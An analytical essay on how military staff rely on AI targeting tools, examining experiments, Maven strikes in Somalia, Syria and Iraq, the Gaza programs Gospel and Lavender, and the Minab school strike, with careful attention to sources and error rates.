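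The cadets were too quick to shoot, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that they tended to hesitate. They report that in clear video 96.1% of decisions were correct when the right choice was to hold fire, and only 68.9% when it was to shoot. The percentages can't mean this, because the clips were divided equally between armed and unarmed people, so the overall rate would be 82.5%, but it was 77.6%. The figures do fit if 96.1% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were. On this reading, nearly a third of the shots hit someone holding a camera or a phone, and the cadets fired in about two thirds of the clips when only half called for it.

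Labels could hardly help with the rifle, because nearly everyone was already right, but a correct label could have prevented a killing in the case of the camera, and might sometimes have done so. The statistical model estimates only one effect of labels for each series, so it can't show whether they helped with the camera in particular. But accuracy was not visibly higher in the clips with correct labels, as it should have been if those labels had stopped most of these shootings.

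The researchers argue that the cadets' preference for their own reading of a situation, including body language, supports keeping humans in control of weapons. The camera clips weaken that argument, because there the cadets' own judgement failed. After each clip, the cadets said whether they felt they had decided correctly. Their confidence was overwhelmingly high even when they were wrong, and it was higher in the blurred round, where they made more mistakes.

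Participants complained that the scenes were repetitive and the enemy too obvious, and some found 20 seconds so long that they felt no urgency. A gunner's task also differs from a staff's. He has to decide whether an object is a rifle or a camera, and a better picture would settle the question. An analyst who asks whether the driver of the white pickup is a courier can't find out by looking harder, so she can rely less on her own perception when a program gives her an answer. That could make her more dependent on the program than the cadets were.

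### What senior officers want from a system

Officers who command staffs also decide which systems those staffs will use. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, the researcher Paul Lushenko describes the results of his October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the United States will draw its future generals and admirals.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which each participant judges hypothetical systems whose features the researcher varies at random. Comparing the average judgements of systems with and without a feature shows how much that feature matters to participants, even if they could not have explained it themselves. The Australian study used a related design, but its cadets responded by firing or holding fire.

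The officers could be sceptical of working alongside AI, whereas US military planning, in Lushenko's view, assumes that service members will trust it automatically. The officers' willingness to work with AI depended on the system's technical features, how a force would use it in operations, and who would oversee it. The same kinds of consideration shaped their trust in AI for strategic decisions, which are made well above the level of a single strike. In the copy of the article in Brookings' *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko calls these results the first experimental evidence on military attitudes of trust in human-machine teams.

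The survey can show which descriptions of a system appeal to senior officers. This is useful because these officers will help choose the software, and because a contractor can write a description to suit them. Lushenko describes the officers' trust as "tightly calibrated", but the survey is not evidence of calibrated reliance. The systems were invented and have no track record, so nobody can check whether the officers trusted the right ones.

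The officers also had an advantage over a night shift because the survey described each system to them. The analyst looking at the pickup sees a box and a score of 0.8. She may not know how thoroughly anyone has tested the program, or whether the tests included dusty evening video. Without that information, she can't apply the officers' standards even if she shares them.

### Stated trust and observed choices

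In the Australian study, the researchers asked the cadets after each clip how the labels had affected their decision, so the cadets' answers can be compared with what they did. In the blurred round, cadets reported a positive or negative effect for 62% of the clips with correct labels and 67% of those with wrong labels, but their accuracy was about the same with both. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues interpret the cadets' answers as a sign that people rely more on labels when they can't see well. The decisions don't support this, although the sample is too small to rule it out.

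When cadets reported a label's effect, they may have been describing how it made them feel. A label can please people by agreeing with them, or unsettle them by disagreeing, without changing their decision. In clear video, cadets reported a positive effect from 19.4% of the wrong labels. The researchers suggest that these cadets had misread the scene and found that the label agreed with them.

The students in Skitka's experiment showed the opposite mismatch: they underrated their aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions. People can therefore report that a machine influenced them when their choices show no sign of it, and they can follow a machine that they underrate. A survey score for trust, whether high or low, does not reliably predict what an officer will do with a particular match.

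The Israeli experiments fall between a survey and a record of real work. A decision to approve a simulated strike is harder to fake than an opinion about AI, but nobody dies if it is wrong and no target escapes if it is too cautious. The experiments are the best evidence so far on how soldiers judge recommendations from a program compared with those from a human analyst when both present the same kind of case. In a real headquarters, the two are often hard to separate. By the time a target flagged by software reaches the approving commander, an analyst has nominated it, a lawyer has reviewed it, and both their names are on the folder. A commander who distrusts software may approve the strike because he believes a human analyst recommended it.

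## Strike records and investigations from Somalia, Syria, Iraq and Afghanistan

Experimenters can plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it, but researchers who study real strikes depend on what witnesses, reporters and armed forces disclose. Armed forces seldom disclose whether software helped to find a target. The most useful records are a before-and-after comparison from Somalia, investigations of two strikes in Syria and Iraq to which software may have contributed, and accounts of a strike in Kabul that went wrong without software.

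### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that records reports of civilian harm, published an analysis of US strikes in Somalia. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses December 2017 as the dividing line because, according to Manson's book on Project Maven, the project's algorithms reached US special operators at Somalia's Baledogle airbase that month. The table compares the two years before with the two years after. Its counts come from a summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the third row is calculated from the first two.

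| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Share of strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Airwars gathers its data from US and Somali news media, military statements, other researchers, freedom-of-information requests and social media, so its list includes strikes the US military has never acknowledged. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023), which drew on the same data, counted 329 likely US strikes on al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda, of which US Africa Command had claimed 245. Several foreign forces operate in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns against assuming that Somali officials mean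 the United States when they mention international partners.

Shabibi's totals add up to at least 104 civilian deaths in four years. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 since 2007 for strikes that US forces declared or probably carried out, so Shabibi's totals probably include some of the less certain cases.

The official count is far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven allegations from the first half of 2019, involving at least 18 civilians killed or wounded, and it accepted none of them. According to The Intercept (2019), the command first announced that the El Buur strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and it took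 a year to correct this.

In reply to the 2026 analysis, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article contains no reply from the Pentagon.

### Why the rise can't be assigned to the software

Shabibi names several other possible causes. In 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The new rules were looser and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military also used private contractors more. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a wider investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, which also linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm a commander may accept.

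The timing suggests that the rules mattered more than the software for the number of strikes. Trump made his declaration in the spring, so about nine months of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in those months, a rate of about 45 a year, and 47 in 2018, the first full year with Maven in the country. The pace hardly changed when the algorithms arrived. It did rise in 2019, to 63 strikes according to Common Dreams, and Maven may have contributed to that increase. (These counts are lower than Airwars' because they leave out many alleged strikes.)

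The operators also didn't use the software consistently. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that the special operators in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it. With help from a contractor, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles. During one live raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom no one watching the video had seen. But more than half of its detections were wrong, so disconnecting it was a sensible response. That decision is some of the only evidence from Somalia about how staff treated the software. It also means that an unknown share of the 153 later strikes had no help from Maven.

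More strikes would have meant more deaths even if each strike had been no more dangerous than before. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per 100 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, which one or two very bad strikes could explain. It is also uncertain whether the share of strikes that harmed civilians rose. If civilians were harmed in 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones, the data are compatible, allowing for chance, with anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

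The comparison is more useful for testing the claim that such tools protect civilians. Defense One's *Special operators hope AI can reduce civilian deaths in combat* (2024) reports that US officials have expressed this hope for special operations in particular. If Maven had made strikes in Somalia much safer and nothing else had changed, deaths per strike should have fallen. They rose, and Shabibi is right that the figures contain no evidence of a benefit.

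These totals don't rule out a benefit, however. If the looser rules alone would have doubled the toll from 39 to 78 deaths per 100 strikes, the recorded 52 would mean that something, perhaps the software, had prevented a third of the deaths. Nobody has evidence for this, and the same totals would also fit a program that made every strike slightly worse.

Total civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes, as in Shereshevsky's example. A program that cut civilian deaths per strike by a fifth but helped a command strike twice as often would raise the total by 60%. Shabibi notes that the rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose, which includes finding more targets faster.

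Somalia may also be a poor guide to other places. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of the article, Shabibi reports that Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration work, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Developers first trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so the algorithms should have had an advantage there. According to Manson, the first models detected objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%.

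To separate the software's effect from that of the rules, a researcher would need to compare strikes made with and without the software in the same months and under the same rules. If the Pentagon has the information needed for this comparison, it keeps it secret.

### The van near Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the house near Barisha, in north-western Syria, where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. During the raid, US aircraft attacked a van on a nearby road. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and tore off the right hand of their passenger, Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press and did not know that al-Baghdadi or US troops were in the area.

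The military's account comes from a June 2020 assessment, which the US broadcaster NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon. *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), Michigan Public's publication of NPR's investigation, gives the timings. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had been fighting moments earlier. It turned towards the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to ward it off. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of the van, then struck the van.

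The assessment treated the driver's failure to stop as hostile intent. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour, he would have had only two or three seconds to react on the unlit road. At that speed, the troops would already have watched the van for about 25 seconds. They had fired two volleys near the village earlier to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat says he and his friends saw no such warning.

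The other evidence against the men was weak. A pilot thought secondary explosions meant there were weapons in the van, and aircraft fired again as the men fled, but the assessment could not establish what had exploded. In 2019 a defence official cited initial reports that someone in the van had fired at US helicopters, but an internal email withdrew this claim in 2020. Michigan Public's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) reports that the military found no weapons.

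Central Command nevertheless rejected the claim of civilian harm. Its assessors questioned NPR's sources but apparently never contacted Barakat. They also objected that the photographs of the van lacked metadata, the hidden record of when and where someone took a picture. An Airwars researcher writes in Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* that the group had found no request for metadata in some 1,300 earlier reviews. Many social media services strip metadata automatically, so few pictures from a war zone could meet this standard.

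The assessment's analyst recommended a top-secret annex explaining why the men counted as combatants, "if the existing intelligence so supports". Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it. In August 2024, MPR News' *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* reported a second review. According to The Public's Radio, this review was to make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. Shabibi writes that the Pentagon never released the result.

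Manson's 2026 book was the first account of the attack to mention software. According to Shabibi's summary of her account, most US surveillance was watching the compound when Maven's algorithms detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

Manson's reporting supports the claim that a machine detected the vehicle first. NPR's evidence for who the men were and why they were on the road is Barakat's testimony and receipts showing that he had taken olives to a press in the preceding days. The Pentagon's assessment gives the distances and times, and shows how little evidence the military had that the men were fighters. None of these sources establishes how long before 11:26 the machine detected the van, what the commander saw on a screen, or whether troops on the ground would have noticed the van anyway. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection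 preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, cites only The Intercept's article, so it adds no independent confirmation.

Even if the account is complete, the program correctly reported a vehicle. People decided that the vehicle was hostile because of its direction and its failure to stop within seconds of a warning. Larry Lewis, an adviser on civilian casualties at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), told NPR that troops had mistaken civilians for a threat, an error he considers common. The strike is therefore a poor example of automation bias, unless the staff treated the software's flag itself as evidence against the people in the van.

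The detection could still have contributed to the deaths by drawing attention to a van that might otherwise have driven past. It could equally have helped to save the men, because troops who learn of a vehicle two minutes earlier have time to block the road or give a warning that a driver can understand. Whether the software gave them that time depends on when it detected the van, which has not been published.

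### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three people at a US base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. Airwars identified him in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, and asked Central Command whether software had helped to choose the target.

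Officials have confirmed al-Rawi's death. The Defense Department accepted that the strikes caused one civilian casualty, and it sent his brother a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025. The letter did not explain what had happened, and the brother says the family received no compensation from the US military.

They have also confirmed that Central Command used Maven at the time. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then the command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." Airwars reports that she was describing that night's targets. *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, Newswav's copy of The Independent's report, includes her next sentence, about "more opportunities to target in the last 60 to 90 days", which sounds more like general practice. None of her quoted remarks refers to the parked car.

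When the reporters asked about that strike, a spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI in the targeting process, then added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars considers these answers contradictory. Both could be true if the investigators had no record to consult, but then the first answer would be very little evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. The United States admits killing Al-Rawi, a civilian, on a night when its forces probably used Maven, but nobody has shown that Maven contributed to his death.

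Confirming that AI was used would not establish what part it played in the strike. "AI-assisted" can mean that software had searched the area weeks earlier, that it was the first to flag the car, or that the commander would not have ordered the strike without it. The software would be a cause of the strike only in the last case, and even then the car might have been a legitimate target. Al-Rawi was a bystander, so the fatal mistake may have been leaving him out of the collateral damage estimate or failing to check the street again just before the attack. A program that detected people could have prevented either mistake, so it is just as important to know whether the staff had one and switched it on.

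Better records are feasible. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If staff kept that notice in the target folder, along with the program's score and the time each person saw it, an investigator could trace the program's part in a strike. The notice would be of little use if it was lost when staff condensed the folder.

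### Kabul without a recommender

In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Kraus writes that Maven had no part in the strike. The official review blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. As at Barisha, the military claimed that a secondary explosion had followed the strike. It later admitted that the Kabul claim was wrong.

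Staff also make mistakes that kill civilians without machine recommendations, so a civilian death in a strike that used software is not enough to condemn the software. Both critics and supporters would need to know how often similar staff make the same mistakes with and without it.

One member of the Maven team argued that the ten Afghans would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Kraus's history of the project casts doubt on this explanation. Maven had reached at least eight sites in Afghanistan by 2018, and Google's algorithms supported the work there. The team kept using them after Google's contract ended in 2019, until early 2020, when Apple bought the company that maintained them. Google's withdrawal may have delayed the project, but the military already had a version of the technology in the country.

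The argument also assumes that the program would have corrected the particular mistake. Software that only identifies a car can't show the driver's purpose. A program that matched the car to a suspect's, or scored its route as suspicious, could have made matters worse by giving the staff a number that supported their belief. A detector that found people near the target would have been more useful, because its output would have conflicted with the plan. But staff who were already discounting contrary evidence might have discounted that too.

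The El Buur strike is a better example for supporters of the technology. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center (2023), apparently of the same strike, describes a task force that mistook a woman and child for one adult man and never knew how many people it had killed. Computer vision is suited to counting people, and a count of two would have given staff who saw one person a specific reason to look again. However, the strike came four months after Maven arrived in Somalia, and neither Africa Command's admission nor the investigation's summary shows whether the task force was running the software.

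CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* finds many points at which software could address known causes of civilian harm, often with existing techniques. How well it would work depends on how accurate the detector is and what its developers trained it to find. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) puts Maven's success at identifying objects at roughly 60%. At that rate, staff who assumed a street was empty because the software detected no one would often make omission errors. A review of Manson's book in Inside Story concludes that the Maven team mainly wanted better targeting to save soldiers' lives and seems to have given little attention to civilian casualties. To prevent another strike like the one in Kabul, developers would have to measure how often the software misses bystanders as well as enemies.

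## Accounts from people who used the tools in Gaza and in American headquarters

Some people who used the software have talked to journalists. They can describe what an officer saw on the screen and how long she looked at it, which strike records rarely show. Most spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military denies much of what its officers said, so it matters who made each claim and how many others supported it. The most detailed testimony comes from Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

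### What Gospel and Lavender are reported to do

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other objects, and Lavender deals with people. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirm that both exist. According to the IDF's fullest official description (2024, updated October 2026), Gospel combines data from separate databases and suggests objects that are more likely to have a military connection, and an analyst then examines them.

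The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people, many of them anonymously, for a December 2024 report. They described Gospel as a collection of hundreds of predictive algorithms that analyze intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said that such tools did a week's work in half an hour. Analysts vetted the suggestions, and a senior officer added those that passed to the "target bank", the military's stored list of targets.

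Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, according to sources who spoke to the Post and to two Israeli sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call. It learns from data on known members and looks for the same features among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A person's score rises if they share a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often change phones or addresses. Lavender resembles the NSA's SKYNET but uses many more kinds of data.

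In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. But in 2023 the commander of the data-science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had told an audience at Tel Aviv University about a machine that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, with a threshold that his side set. +972 and Local Call obtained footage of the lecture. The military first used the system he described in May 2021, and the outlets do not quote him naming it, so it may not have been Lavender. However, the IDF denied using any system of that kind, so its denial can be accurate only if it had stopped using the one he described.

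### Six officers' account of Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers who served in the war and used AI to generate targets. The article refers to several of them by single letters. The number of sources behind its best-known claims varies, and some of those claims rest on one person.

| Claim | Who makes it | IDF position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four of the six | No list of people approved for attack exists |
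| A check of a sample found 90% linked to Hamas | Unnumbered "sources"; B. gives the same rate | Gives no error rate |
| A review took about 20 seconds | B., a senior officer | An analyst must examine every target independently |
| The only check on identity was that the target was male | B. and unnumbered "sources" | The same |
| A strike on a junior militant could kill 15 or 20 civilians | Two | Officers assess each strike individually |

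In earlier wars, the officers said, the military attacked individuals in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after lengthy cross-checking of evidence. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it used Lavender to identify them.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred randomly chosen names by hand. When 90% proved to have links to Hamas, the military approved wide use of the lists. From then on, the sources said, officers had to treat Lavender's mark much like an order and did not need to look at the data behind it. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each person and handled dozens a day. He checked that the voice on the phone was a man's, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He thought he had added nothing "apart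 from being a stamp of approval". The 20 seconds covered only the target's identity, and permission to bomb still depended on a check of collateral damage.

This check could not reveal that Lavender had marked a man by mistake. According to B., most of its mistakes involved a militant who had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. Sources said it also wrongly marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, tracked marked men and alerted an officer when one entered his family's home. Aircraft then bombed the home.

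The six disagree about how long this lasted. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. Another source said the military put everyone Lavender had marked into the tracking programs a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. has the dates right, the sweeping approval came just as the bombing of junior militants was ending. People often misremember dates by a week or two, and here an error of that size could change the number of attacks by thousands.

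### What a 10% error rate would mean for 37,000 people

Staff drew the sample from people Lavender had selected, so the 10% is the share of its marks that were wrong, not the share of innocent people it marked. A tenth of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but that many did not necessarily die by mistake. B. said that the military "took out thousands of people", but nobody has published how many of the 37,000 it attacked.

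The sample was also small. If it contained 300 names, chance alone would make any rate from about 7% to 13% plausible, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

A bigger problem is that the checkers counted a mark as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, which also employed Gaza's police and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said it bothered him that the training data included civil defence workers, because this made the program more likely to mark civilians. If one in ten of the 33,300 marks counted as correct belonged to a policeman or rescue worker with no part in the fighting, the number of errors would rise to about 7,000, or 19% of the list.

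The error rate also depends on where officers set the threshold. B. said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran out of targets, and that 37,000 was the peak. Suppose the staff took its sample when 20,000 people were above the threshold and 2,000 of them were errors. If the next 17,000 had weaker scores and 30% of them were errors, the full list would contain about 7,100 errors, or 19%, but officers could still truthfully cite a test that found 10%.

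Checking the target's sex would help only a little. If a quarter of the 3,700 errors were women, removing them would leave 2,775 wrongly marked men, just under 8% of the remaining list. The error rate also leaves out everyone else in the house, even when Lavender marks the right person.

Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. The Post reports that the military's target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock in the early days of the war. If each worked 12 hours a day, they could have spent an hour on every name and finished in just over ten days. They had other work, and presumably not all were analysts, but the calculation suggests that keeping reviews brief was a matter of priorities. One of the six defended this choice because he thought an officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant. He accepted that some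 attacks would hit the wrong person.

### The military's denial and the Post's sources

The IDF says it is "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them for unlawful strikes. Under its rules, an analyst has to identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. Neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the only basis for identifying a target. In a November 2023 statement, the IDF acknowledged "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to a copy at the AI Incident Database of an interview with Yuval Abraham, the journalist who reported the story. That statement is compatible with the denial if "produce" meant suggesting objects to an analyst, but it describes the kind of speed that worried critics.

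Most of the IDF's reply describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) finds the accounts fairly easy to reconcile for this reason. He thinks the tools were meant to help analysts find material, but that officers used them to confirm targets in the fury after 7 October. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews.

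Elliott also tests the pace against the IDF's own announcements that it had struck 3,600 targets after 100 hours. He estimates that ten military lawyers were on duty at any time and doubts that they could have carefully reviewed 36 targets an hour. At that rate, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target. But those 100 hours ended more than a week before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. The figures are evidence that the military worked in haste, but it could have done so without Lavender.

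In a comment beneath the article, a former US military lawyer named Cox objected that Elliott had trusted unnamed sources too readily. He added that a force need not have a lawyer review every target, so a shortage of lawyers does not prove that a command was reckless. He had reviewed thousands of target files himself, and several times his questions had prevented a mistake that would have killed civilians. His objection about the sources has some merit, since Elliott's explanation of how officers used the tools depends on their testimony.

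Sources told the Post that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, so 20 seconds was not the general rule. Two people said that before the war, a Lavender prediction had to be confirmed by two pieces of human intelligence, and that the military reduced this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person confirmed that at certain times staff only had to establish that the target was male. This person thought halving the work was acceptable in a war, but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

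The Post also describes software that estimated how many people were still in an area. The soldier said his unit used it for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It divided the number of people in a district, estimated from phones connecting to a nearby mast, by the number who normally lived there. A result of 25% or less produced a green light, and the case went to a commander. If a district normally has 4,000 residents and 1,000 phones connect, counting one person per phone gives 25%. But if half the people there are children without phones, 2,000 are present and the true figure is 50%. A district average also can't show that one building is full while its neighbours are empty. The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the process more accurate, but it published no figures that would let anyone check this.

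### An order to accept a threshold

Some researchers think that the decisions of Israeli commanders mattered more than the habits of the officers who used the software. Sylvia (2025), in the yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean, argues that the threshold for identifying a target shapes a whole campaign, and that a low threshold could make the bombing effectively indiscriminate even if the system is accurate. After +972 Magazine's first report on Gospel, international lawyers and specialists in military AI also stressed to the magazine that the killing resulted from human decisions. The Post's sources support this view. They said the requirement was lowered from two pieces of human intelligence to one, so an officer who stopped at one was following the new rule.

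An officer whose commander has told him to treat every Lavender mark as an order is following instructions rather than judging the machine's accuracy, so he isn't showing automation bias. Soldiers in Shereshevsky's experiments were warier of a program than of human analysts, and the officer might likewise distrust Lavender but still approve every man on the list. Training him to be more sceptical would change little, whereas a commander could remove thousands of names in an afternoon by raising the threshold or requiring a second source.

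A commander can also make this choice with good information. If he knows that one mark in ten is wrong and orders the attacks anyway, he has decided how many mistaken deaths he will accept. People can condemn that decision on moral or legal grounds even though he judged the software correctly. He would be over-relying on the software if he assumed the error rate was still 10% after his officers had lowered the threshold.

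In these accounts, however, commanders don't bear all the responsibility. B. said that officers checked Lavender's results at first and relaxed after finding that it was usually right. Psychologists would predict this loss of vigilance, and B. said it became the protocol. The Gaza division's uncorroborated attacks might also reflect carelessness, since the Post does not report that anyone ordered them. Another of the six said that he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking program "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this had been a serious decision for someone of his rank to make.

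B. said he also trusted the machine because everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he preferred a statistical mechanism to the judgement of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right to distrust the soldier's judgement, but people chose the machine's training data and threshold, and they lowered the threshold under pressure for more targets.

Senior commanders may not have known that they were relying on software. A former senior military official told the Post that intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. Another doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but a commander who read only the report could not scrutinize machine findings differently from human ones.

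### American users of Maven

Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, has described an American artillery targeter who at first doubted the software and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". Like B., he became quicker to approve as he gained experience, but he was reviewing objects in pictures. In Maven's public demonstrations, the user sees a box and a label, which give the program's answer without its reasons. A user who can see a tank in the box hardly needs the reasons. B. was reviewing a claim that a man belonged to an organisation, and he could not tell from a voice on the phone whether it was true.

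The targeter who clicked three times in a row may have stopped looking, or he may have glanced at each picture and agreed with the label, which takes an experienced person about a second.

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise that shows how the human check is supposed to work. Soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps studied satellite images that a program had just scanned. The program flagged a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted them to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The soldiers could examine the same images the program had scanned. They also had only one tank to consider, and much more time than someone approving a long list.

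*138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence* (Lyddane, 2024) describes a U.S. National Guard brigade that used Maven daily while supporting Operation Inherent Resolve, the campaign against Islamic State. Central Command had directed the brigade to use Maven, so its use is not evidence that the staff trusted the program. Lyddane, a chief warrant officer in the brigade, was writing for an official website, where he was unlikely to criticize a system his superiors had told him to use.

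### Maven in the war with Iran

Accounts of how staff used Maven in the 2026 war come mainly from officials and from people reporters describe as familiar with the operations. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping in one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Futurism, citing the New York Times's sources, reports that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers.

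These reports do not explain whether a "point of interest" is a building that an analyst should look at again or a proposed target near the top of a list. They also don't give the number of times officers disagreed with the program, or include testimony like B.'s, from someone who reviewed the nominations and describes what he checked. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) credits AI with the pace of the first day, when US forces struck nearly twice as many targets as in the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. Pace alone doesn't show that the review was poor, since staff had probably prepared many of the targets in advance.

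### The school in Minab

On that first day, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that more than 100 schoolchildren were killed. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the US military had preliminarily found the US responsible and identified outdated targeting data as a possible cause.

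WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a US official and a second person briefed on the preliminary findings, who said that Central Command had used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) spoke to more than a dozen people and reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause. Reporters do not name these sources, so several outlets may have spoken to the same officials.

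The Pentagon has confirmed little of this. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the investigation's findings. Airwars noted that this was still the case five months after the strike. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the site of the school.

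The best-supported explanation is therefore outdated data. According to Semafor, a fair amount of public information showed a school on the base, and satellite images showed new walls and a new, separate entrance. A reviewer with only the outdated record would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. She would have needed to compare recent images with older ones, and it is unclear whether anyone requested this.

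This explanation leaves open why nobody updated the record. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said that officials ignored these warnings for the sake of "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, the staff erred by ignoring correct advice from a computer, which is the opposite of automation bias. How blameworthy this was depends partly on how common the warnings were, because an officer who sees the same alert on most folders will soon stop reading it. The published account does not establish whether any warning concerned the school in particular.

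None of the reported findings shows that an AI program proposed the school as a target. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, and Military Times summarised their account as saying that stale data curated by people went into Maven. Maven was therefore involved, because it carried the record, but that doesn't mean a model identified the building. Military Times also quoted a Ukrainian drone executive who thought the strike was a failure of targeting, not of AI, but he had no inside knowledge, so his view is only an informed guess.

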